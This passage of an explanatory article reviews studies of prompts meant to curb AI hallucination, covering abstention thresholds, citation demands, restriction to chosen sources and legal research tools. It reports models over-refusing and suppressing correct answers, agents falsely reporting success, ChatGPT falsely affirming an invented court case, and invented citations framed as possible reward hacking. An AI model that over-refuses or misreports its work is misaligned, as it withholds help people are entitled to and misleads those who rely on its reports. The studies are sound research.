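The tradeoff isn't always so severe. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a system prompt that described situations in which a model shouldn't answer, such as when a question provides too little evidence to settle it. Models abstained more often without answering significantly fewer of the questions they should have answered. This is probably because a careful reader can often tell from the question itself that it has no answer. But if a model has memorized the wrong guarantee period for a kettle, nothing in a question about the guarantee would reveal the error.

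*I-CALM* (2026) offers a direct way to measure how many correct answers a model withholds when it abstains. The model first chooses whether to answer. If it abstains, the tester makes it give its best guess anyway and checks whether the guess is correct. The tested prompt asked for the model's confidence, stated the rewards for answering and abstaining, and added guidance on truthfulness and humility. By this measure, the prompt led the model to abstain more on error-prone questions while still answering questions it would have got right.

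### Whether models refuse the right questions

A more precise instruction would state how sure the model must be. OpenAI proposes the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is a threshold. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

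p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. A model that followed the rule would refuse more often as the threshold rose, starting with the questions it was least sure of.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a version of this rule on four families of small open models, each at three stages of its training. At the 75% threshold, the models refused 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased refusals, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Offering the option to abstain therefore affected refusals far more than changing the threshold did. When the models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so a refusal rate of 91% must have suppressed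 many correct answers.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models refused more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by refusing everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that adding a sentence telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain changed almost nothing.

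Describing the possible fault in a question seems to work better than telling the model to abstain if unsure. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions and deleted the correct option from each. The model could either pick one of the remaining wrong options or abstain. Every prompt stated a penalty for a wrong choice. One version added nothing about when to abstain, another told the model to abstain if unsure, and a third told it to abstain if none of the options was right. The table shows how often four of the models still picked a wrong option, counting only questions they had reliably solved when the right option was there.

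| Model | Penalty only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Telling models to "abstain if unsure" helped some a little and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Naming the fault helped all six models, though all of them still sometimes chose wrong options. Claude Sonnet 5, which was given only the most explicit instruction, still chose a wrong option 19.4% of the time. The size of the penalty made little difference. These figures cover only questions where abstaining was correct, so they don't show whether the explicit instruction also leads models to reject valid options.

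The fault is harder to name when nothing in the prompt shows that information is missing. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 69 cases built from real US National Weather Service alerts. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave false reassurance in 26 cases, for instance by describing conditions as calm while a warning was in force. Fadurudeen then instructed the assistant to say that it couldn't see live alerts and to point people to official sources, and it gave false reassurance in 31 cases. The increase could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but the instruction showed no benefit, and only 12 of the 69 answers disclosed that the assistant couldn't see live alerts. When the assistant received the alerts, it gave no false reassurance.

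Fadurudeen had also built the assistant, labelled all the answers alone, and revised the categories after a first pass, so the exact rates call for some caution. But the labelling was more reliable than an automatic search for telltale phrases, which missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances and wrongly suggested that the disclosure instruction had worked. A team relying on that search would have kept the instruction, believing it was a proven safeguard.

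A similar instruction worked better in an earlier experiment, Failure-Transparent Agents. According to Fadurudeen, telling agents to be open about failures cut their false reports of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. But those agents' tools failed visibly, whereas the weather assistant never received an error message, so it had nothing to report.

With a neutral prompt, the assistant that could see alerts raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where there was no alert. With the finished product's prompt, it never did. One sentence in that prompt told the model that if there were no active alerts, it should say so plainly and briefly and not invent urgency. Fadurudeen tested the sentence by adding it to the neutral prompt and removing it from the product's prompt, and found that it accounted for part of the difference. Like Apple's two sentences, it forbids invention, but it also specifies when the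 rule applies and what to answer instead.

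## Demanding citations

Much prompting advice tells people to make the model name its sources. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking an AI tool for the original source of every number and every statement worth repeating. The suggested prompt asks for a title, author, year, link and the exact sentence that supports the claim. It also tells the model to mark anything it can't source as unverified. People who use AI every day can save a version in the tool's standing instructions.

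This advice rests on the beliefs that a model invents less when it has to cite and that a citation lets the reader check the answer. A company that adds "always cite your sources" to a system prompt often relies on both, but they need separate evidence because the first is about what the model does and the second is about what readers do. Illingworth relies only on the second, saying that the prompt "only gets you something to open" and that the user still has to read it, which takes about two minutes. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* likewise argues that references let doctors and patients verify a medical answer.

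### Three properties of a citation

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant says that the guarantee lasts two years and links to the shop's guarantee page. The link justifies trust in the answer only if the page exists, supports the claim, and was the model's source for it. The page might exist but not state how long the guarantee lasts. Or it might give the two-year figure, but the model took that figure from its training and added the link afterwards. That does no harm until the shop extends the guarantee to three years and updates the page, while the assistant keeps answering "two years" with the same link. The shop can test for this by changing the number on a trial copy of the page and checking whether the answer changes too.

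A cited source can be real and still not support the claim. For example, Illingworth co-wrote a 2018 paper on using poetry to talk about environmental change, which analysed poems from workshops with two community groups. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise it. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper didn't look at memory and contains no such figure. Someone who checked only that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

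A citation can also have the second property without the first. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for links that led to a page other than the named source that still contained the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for what the user intends to do. For example, a genuine page may support a claim about a drug dose and still be ten years out of date.

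### How often models invent references

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references on 101 topics without letting them search. The topics came from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and another asked for the most significant recent advances. Each model answered each prompt three times. In a separate task, Naser gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose the five most relevant.

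This produced 69,557 citations. A program compared each one with records in three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80, and repeated the analysis with a threshold of 65. The table shows the share of invented citations for six of the ten models.

| Model | Invented (threshold 80) | Invented (threshold 65) |
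|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The headline range, 11.4% to 56.8%, uses the stricter threshold. The looser one is probably more accurate. Another model with web search looked up 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Across all ten models, the looser threshold lowers the share of citations counted as invented from 42% to 17%. A newer model isn't always safer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the model it replaced under both thresholds.

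Naser also compared requests for recent work with requests for influential work. At the stricter threshold, the models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for influential work, and all ten did worse on recent work. Both figures are well above the overall 42%, so the comparison can't cover all the citations. It probably leaves out the references that models picked from the supplied list of real papers. If so, 55.0% and 74.1% measure recall from memory, while the lower rates for each model combine recall with copying from the list.

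The control prompt asked the models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite papers, authors or references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them, and that models don't generally tend to produce citations unasked. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. A better control would have asked about the topics without mentioning citations.

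The prompt for recall from memory told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and then to list at least eight. They still invented many references, but without a version that lacked the first instruction, it is unclear whether that instruction helped. The quota may have undermined it. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for five, ten or fifteen computer science references at a time, 108,000 in all. Every model got a smaller share completely right when asked for fifteen than for five. For one of the Qwen3 models, the share fell from 6.8% to 3.1%. The first two references in a list were the most reliable. The choice among eight citation styles made no measurable difference, so there is little point in specifying one to improve accuracy.

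Naser found a way to screen references without looking them up, because real ones tend to recur. When a model gave a reference in only one of its three answers to the same request, a matching paper existed 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the reference came up at least twice. Agreement between models was a better indicator. A matching paper existed for 16.5% of titles that only one model gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. This method only checks whether a paper exists, so Illingworth's paper on poetry would presumably pass.

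The audit left out the largest models and specialised reasoning models, so its rates don't describe the leading products of late 2026. Illingworth reports that invented references have "pretty much stopped" in personal use. Naser also scored only the references, so the audit can't show whether demanding citations makes the rest of an answer more accurate.

### Adding the demand to a question

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to testing the instruction itself. The main experiment used three families of open models. Each family had a base version and three versions with further training in following requests. All twelve answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. They answered each question four times:

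- with no further instruction
- with a demand for at least two academic citations
- with a line saying that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation
- with a request for at least three thorough paragraphs, which didn't mention sources

In the versions with further training, demanding citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length can't explain most of the increase. The three base versions invented fewer references when asked for citations, but mainly because they seldom gave any. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

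A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had a real but obscure one, and the rest had none. The next table gives the share of answers with an invented reference, pooled across all twelve versions.

| Right source | Question alone | Citations demanded | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 11% |
| Obscure | 29% | 51% | 8% |
| None | 55% | 61% | 14% |

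The demand did the most harm where a well-known source existed. Perhaps a model that could recall one correct source invented another to reach the required two, though Naboulsi didn't test this. The questions already called for a source, which helps explain why so many answers contained invented references even without the demand.

Part of the increase comes from how failures were counted. An answer failed if it had a single invented reference, and the demand raised the average number of references from 0.9 to 1.5, which gave each answer more chances to fail. Adjusting for the number of references made the effect much smaller but didn't remove it. A language model classified most of the references, and when Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about one in five of those the model had labeled invented were real. The originally planned analysis, which doesn't include a later correction for references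 that the database check had wrongly accepted, shows a smaller but still large rise in the failure rate, from 31.7% to 57.2%.

So the best available test contradicts the belief that requiring citations makes a model invent less, at least for references and for open models of this size that can't search. It doesn't show whether the claims in the answers became more or less accurate, because Naboulsi, like Naser, scored only the references. For example, an assistant could give the right guarantee term but cite a page that doesn't exist.

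Illingworth's prompt demands sources and also tells the model to mark claims it can't source. Naboulsi tested a demand and a permission separately, and they had opposite effects, so those results don't show whether a prompt that combines them works.

Naboulsi also tested a scoring program that didn't check whether references existed and looked only at surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were in a standard format. In 86% of pairs, it gave a higher score to the answer from a fully trained model than to the one from its base version, even though the trained models invented far more references. When the two answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity. A company that counts how many answers name a source, as in the test of obedience in the first section, could make the same mistake and record the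 instruction as a success while invented references increase.

### Citations already in the prompt

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers supplied the citations and seven models only had to respond to them. The models received true and false claims, either alone or attributed to a real or invented source. Another model then judged whether each response was a hallucination.

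Adding a citation raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. Errors were most common when a true claim came with an invented source. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose by 22 percentage points, to 44%, and DeepSeek V3.2's by three points, to 16%. When the claim was false, an invented citation lowered the error rate for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it for three others.

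Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, though "real" means only that the publication exists. For general-knowledge claims, the researchers used citations from science, medicine and law that had nothing to do with the claim. Doubting a sentence with an unrelated citation is not entirely unreasonable, even if it leads a model to deny a true claim.

These results matter to someone who pastes a paragraph with footnotes into a chat and asks whether it is right. They don't show that a model makes more mistakes when it has to write the citations itself.

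### Links from models that can search

Models that search the web rarely link to a page that doesn't exist, but the page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The system prompt required citations in a set format and a minimum amount of searching. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

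| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who only checks that a link opens, or glances at the page's title, would miss most of the unsupported claims.

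The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link, including some that the model may not have meant to source. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. An unsupported claim can still be true, so a score of 47.7% doesn't mean that more than half of GPT-5.4's statements were false.

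More searching made the citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues ran two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls (each a single use of a search tool). The share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many pages. If so, an instruction to "research thoroughly and cite everything" could produce a report that looks better but has worse citations.

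Medicine has a similar gap. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who independently assessed samples reached similar results. These models are now old, but the newer ones in the PwC study had the same kind of problem.

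In Illingworth's experience, the most common fault today is overstatement, where the source is real but the summary presents a correlation as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2026 study of six models in which extra prompt instructions reduced this kind of error. That suggests a prompt can help when it names a specific fault that the model can check for in the text it is given. The more explicit abstention instructions in the previous section helped in a similar way.

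There is less evidence on whether models draw on the sources they cite. Khurana and colleagues mention research which found that systems with retrieval added up to 57% of their citations after producing the answer. Such a citation may well support the claim, but the reader can't use it to learn where the claim came from, and the answer may stay the same when the source changes.

Software can secure some of these properties without an instruction. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. With web search alone, 28.2% of the references were perfect. Some errors were plausible corrections, such as changing an author's unfamiliar first name to a more common one. Access to a bibliographic database raised the share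 of perfect references to 47.1%. When the model only chose the paper and the database wrote the reference straight into a file, the share rose to 82.7%. Most of the remaining errors were references to the wrong paper, often because the description fitted several. This method ensures that the source exists and its details are right, but someone still has to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

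### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have to cite earlier decisions, so asking a model to help write a court filing implicitly asks it for citations, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. They had submitted a filing that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and what its source was, it falsely replied that the case was real and was in the main legal databases.

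Naboulsi's results suggest that demanding citations increases invented references most in law. On questions about US federal case law, demanding two citations raised the share of answers with an invented reference from 18% to 54%. In medicine the share rose from 44% to 54%, and in other scientific fields from 39% to 48%. The legal figures are less certain because the model that judged the references had no access to a case-law database. In a test that Naboulsi cites, specialised tools that search such databases still gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time.

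Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. It shows that many people didn't check their citations, even though they had a professional duty to do so and a good deal to lose. It can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and there is no count of the filings for which lawyers used AI without this problem.

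### Whether readers open the sources

A citation can make a reader less inclined to check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants asked a website any question they liked and got an answer from ChatGPT. Each answer came with a randomly chosen number of citations (zero, one or five). Some participants saw links found by a Google search for the answer, and others saw links found for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random. Those who checked the links trusted the answers less.

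The first result is strong evidence because the participants who saw citations were chosen at random. The second is weaker because participants decided whether to check, and those who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The website searched for the links after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even the relevant links weren't its source.

Doctors describe something similar in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands. The physicians who checked references said that doing so gave them a sense of security. One preferred the search tool Perplexity because it shows which sources it uses. Looking at the list of sources is a reasonable way to spot an unreliable website, but checking whether a source supports the answer requires reading it. The PwC study found that most links lead to a relevant page,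 so someone who only looks at where an answer comes from will usually be reassured, even when the source doesn't support it.

A customer of the kettle shop is even less likely than a doctor to read the source. If the assistant links to the guarantee page when it says the guarantee lasts three years, the link may keep the customer from phoning to ask. Illingworth's request for the exact supporting sentence could help, because a program can search the linked page for that sentence before the customer sees the answer. The search would catch an invented quotation, but a person would still have to judge whether a genuine one supports the claim.

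## Restricting the model to chosen sources

An organisation can try to choose the model's sources in advance instead of asking for them afterwards. Suppose the kettle shop wants every answer about guarantees to come from the manufacturer's terms. An employee could add the line "Answer according to the manufacturer's terms" to the prompt, or paste in the terms with the words "Use only the text below". A developer could instead connect the assistant to a search program that can reach only those terms. These methods enforce very different things, though people describe all of them as restricting the model to a trusted source.

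A model told to "answer according to the manufacturer's terms" has to rely on whatever it learned about those terms in training, because the instruction doesn't retrieve them. It may have learned nothing about them and still write "according to the manufacturer." Pasting in the terms gives the model the right text, but whether it keeps to that text depends on how well it follows the instruction. The search program enforces a limit, because it can't add pages from outside its collection to the prompt. But the model can still misread the pages it receives or draw on what it learned in training.

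### Naming a source the model has to remember

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested instructions that name a source without supplying it. They added various sentences to questions for ChatGPT, which had no access to documents, and asked it for an answer and an explanation. A program then measured how much of the explanation matched Wikipedia word for word. It split the text into strings of 25 characters, or about five words, and calculated

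quoting score = strings found in Wikipedia ÷ all strings in the text

Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and a random sample of other documents scored 17%. The table shows results for two sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Sentence added to the question | Quoting score (Natural Questions) | Correct (Natural Questions) | Correct (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
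| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

The sentence with "only" raised quoting the most, but accuracy rose by one point on one set and fell by about one point on the other. Naming Reddit reduced quoting from Wikipedia by six points and lowered accuracy by only one or two points. So the named source affected the wording of the explanations much more than the correctness of the answers. The sentence written as if ChatGPT had already found a quotation lowered accuracy much more, by five to eight points.

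Other tests gave somewhat better results. Naming the US tax code raised the quoting score on a set of tax cases from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%. Naming PubMed, a database of medical research, raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 53.3% to 54.0%. An older OpenAI model gained more from the "only" sentence, giving about a fifth more correct answers on Natural Questions.

Weller and colleagues argue that more quoting means fewer hallucinations. When they checked samples of answers by hand, 20% of those with the lowest quoting scores contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of those with the highest. But quoting scores were also higher for questions about popular subjects, which models tend to know better. That could explain at least part of the difference, so it doesn't follow that telling a model to quote more would remove errors.

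Retrieving documents helped far more than naming them in the prompt. The best retrieval systems of the time answered 60.4% of Natural Questions correctly, though they also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. *According to* is now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), moved the idea from the prompt into training by teaching a model to prefer whichever of its own answers quoted the most.

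### When the documents lack the answer

No model can follow "use only the text below" literally, because its output always depends on its training as well as the prompt. It needs that training even to understand the documents, for example to recognise that "24 months' cover" answers a question about a two-year guarantee. The instruction is best read as meaning that the facts in the answer should come from the documents.

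*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a model can combine supplied documents with knowledge from its training. The question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. The film starred Christina Applegate, who played Kelly Bundy in the series, so a model can answer correctly by taking her name from the documents and the role from its training.

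The same process can produce an error at the kettle shop. Suppose the page says that a kettle "comes with the manufacturer's guarantee" but doesn't say for how long. The model takes the guarantee from the page and adds "two years", because many appliances have a two-year guarantee. If the guarantee actually lasts three years, the customer gets a false answer with a link to a real page about that kettle.

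To measure how often models fill such gaps, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions by hand according to whether the documents were sufficient, meaning that they contained enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The documents were insufficient for 52 of the questions (45%). The prompt told the models to answer "using only the provided search results". The table shows how the models responded to those 52 questions.

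| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

A model that kept to the documents would have declined all 52 questions, but the models answered between 27% and 50% of them. GPT-4o's correct answers also went beyond the documents, whether the missing fact came from its training or a guess. The prompt didn't include permission to decline, so adding it might have reduced the wrong answers.

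The models did much better when the documents were sufficient to answer the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then wrong only 3.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 12.7%. Gemma 27B, the weakest of the five, was still wrong on a quarter of these questions.

Supplying documents also made some models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Part of the drop is intended, since retrieved documents often contain the answer, but the models also became more likely to answer when the documents didn't contain it.

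An organisation could block every answer for which the documents are insufficient, but this would also remove many correct answers. On three larger public sets of questions, the best models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient, sometimes by luck on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues built a more selective filter. One model classifies the documents as sufficient or insufficient, the answering model estimates its own confidence, and a simple formula combining the two determines whether the system answers. The filter increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, and developers can make it stricter or looser.

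None of this shows what the word "only" does, because every model in the comparison received the same instruction. An ablation would remove just that instruction, keep the questions and documents fixed, and count how many unsupported answers and how many correct answers the instruction prevented. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* held the supplied text fixed, but varied an instruction to abstain instead. The models in *Sufficient Context* also date from 2024. Newer models may follow the restriction better, or they may have learned more in training and fill gaps correctly more often, which would make violations harder to notice.

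Newer systems can also look for missing documents. *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), reports that older designs search once and then write, so the model can't search for what the results lack. Newer designs let the model read the first results, reword the query and search again. This should reduce how often the retrieved documents are insufficient, but repeated searching can't find a fact that isn't in the permitted collection.

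### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, now sell AI tools that search their own databases and write answers from the results. Both companies advertised this as protection against hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in its Westlaw tool. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters acquired, said its assistant did not make up facts because it could answer only from reliable sources or not at all.

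In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that had changed or differed between places. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, publicly registered the questions before the test, which prevented it from choosing questions afterwards because they had produced bad answers.

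Legal experts scored each answer by hand. They counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims. When another expert independently scored a sample, the scores matched 85% of the time.

| Tool | Material it could search | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
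|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, laws and legal guidance | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, laws and editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by in-house lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest collection and gave by far the most incomplete answers. Its complete answers weren't especially reliable either. About 46% of them were hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

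All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents, which supports the idea that retrieval reduces hallucinations. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have increased its errors. They also tested whole products, so the comparison can't separate the effect of restricting the sources from the effects of everything else the companies built.

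A vendor's promise can be true in a narrow sense and still mislead. For example, when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case with an opinion written by someone else.

In another test, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. The Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022, but the tool described it as current law. It cited three articles from its own collection that all discuss the change, one of them in its title. The restriction had worked, since the tool found the right articles, but the answer contradicted them. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may favour a rule that was common in its training over the text it retrieves. That would fit this error, but they couldn't see inside the product.

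The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved and work out likely causes for many hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61%. In one case, it mistook a court's description of the defendant's announcement for the court's own recognition of players' rights to digital content in the game *Second Life*. Limiting the model to better sources wouldn't prevent this kind of misreading.

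One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made errors harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that the database had flagged as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have led readers to discover that the case had been overruled.

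### The vendors' replies and a later test

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. *AI on Trial* explains that the company designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its articles, and never meant it for research into cases and statutes. This is a good defence of the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not of the false ones. The researchers had tested that tool first because the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. When they got access and tested the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often.

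Thomson Reuters then disputed the Westlaw figures. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported that June that Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, had put Westlaw's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford result might be lower because the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

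Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately asked challenging questions and don't present the results as everyday error rates. But Westlaw also made many errors on general research questions, which are the normal use of such a tool. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, far more than "nearly zero".

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, without giving a number, that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had since released an improved version. It also clarified that the "linked" citations it had promised are ones the user can open and review. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the same study as advertising, because Lexis+ AI had been accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. In May 2025, LexisNexis still listed retrieval from "only authoritative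 LexisNexis content" among the ways its product reduces hallucination risk.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) later compared three restricted legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT, which could search the open web. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the legal tools scored six points higher on average, but ChatGPT scored higher on questions that needed the latest information. Access to a legal database therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the accuracy of the answers.

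Unlike the tool that described an abandoned standard as current law, ChatGPT also acknowledged on eight questions that it couldn't find the right documents. It still answered these from its own knowledge, which sometimes earned partial credit. An organisation could choose this as a compromise, since the user gets an answer and knows that no document supports it. Declining would be safer in fields where people may act on the answer without checking it.

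The 2025 results don't show whether the tools from the Stanford study have improved. The market leaders are missing, as Legal IT Insider notes in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for legal research in its previous study chose not to take part in this one. Some of the Stanford findings may also be out of date, because both companies have since released newer products.

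### Where restriction helps and what it costs

Fetching relevant documents is the best-supported part of the practice. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) reviewed 44 studies, 18 of them on retrieval, and report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%. They rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality, and the studies differed too much to combine statistically. The estimate is for retrieval in general, so a hospital can't assume that forbidding other sources would reduce hallucinations further.

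Restriction makes most sense when one collection is the authority on the question, as with tax forms. In *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, Shanivendra (2026) built a system that answers only from official tax documents, cites the pages it uses and declines when they don't support an answer. Shanivendra reports better citations and fewer unsupported claims. A general search might add advice from another state or an old blog post, and excluding the rest of the web removes those risks. The kettle shop is similarly the authority on its delivery charges, because it sets them.

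The narrower the collection, the fewer questions the model can answer from it, as the results for Ask Practical Law AI show. As with instructions to abstain, counting only false answers would not reveal this drawback.

A trusted collection can also contain outdated information. Legal databases keep overruled decisions because lawyers need them, so a tool that searches only such a database can still retrieve law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, even though it cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck the ban down.

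If the source is wrong, a model that follows the restriction will give a wrong answer. *Sufficient Context* defines documents as sufficient even when the answer they contain is false, so a check for sufficiency won't catch the error. Suppose the manufacturer has extended the kettle's two-year guarantee but the shop's page still lists the old term. An assistant that searched the web might find the new term, but one that follows the restriction will keep telling customers "two years". A shop that restricts its assistant to its own pages therefore needs someone to keep those pages up to date.

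## Expert roles, rewards, threats and "think step by step"

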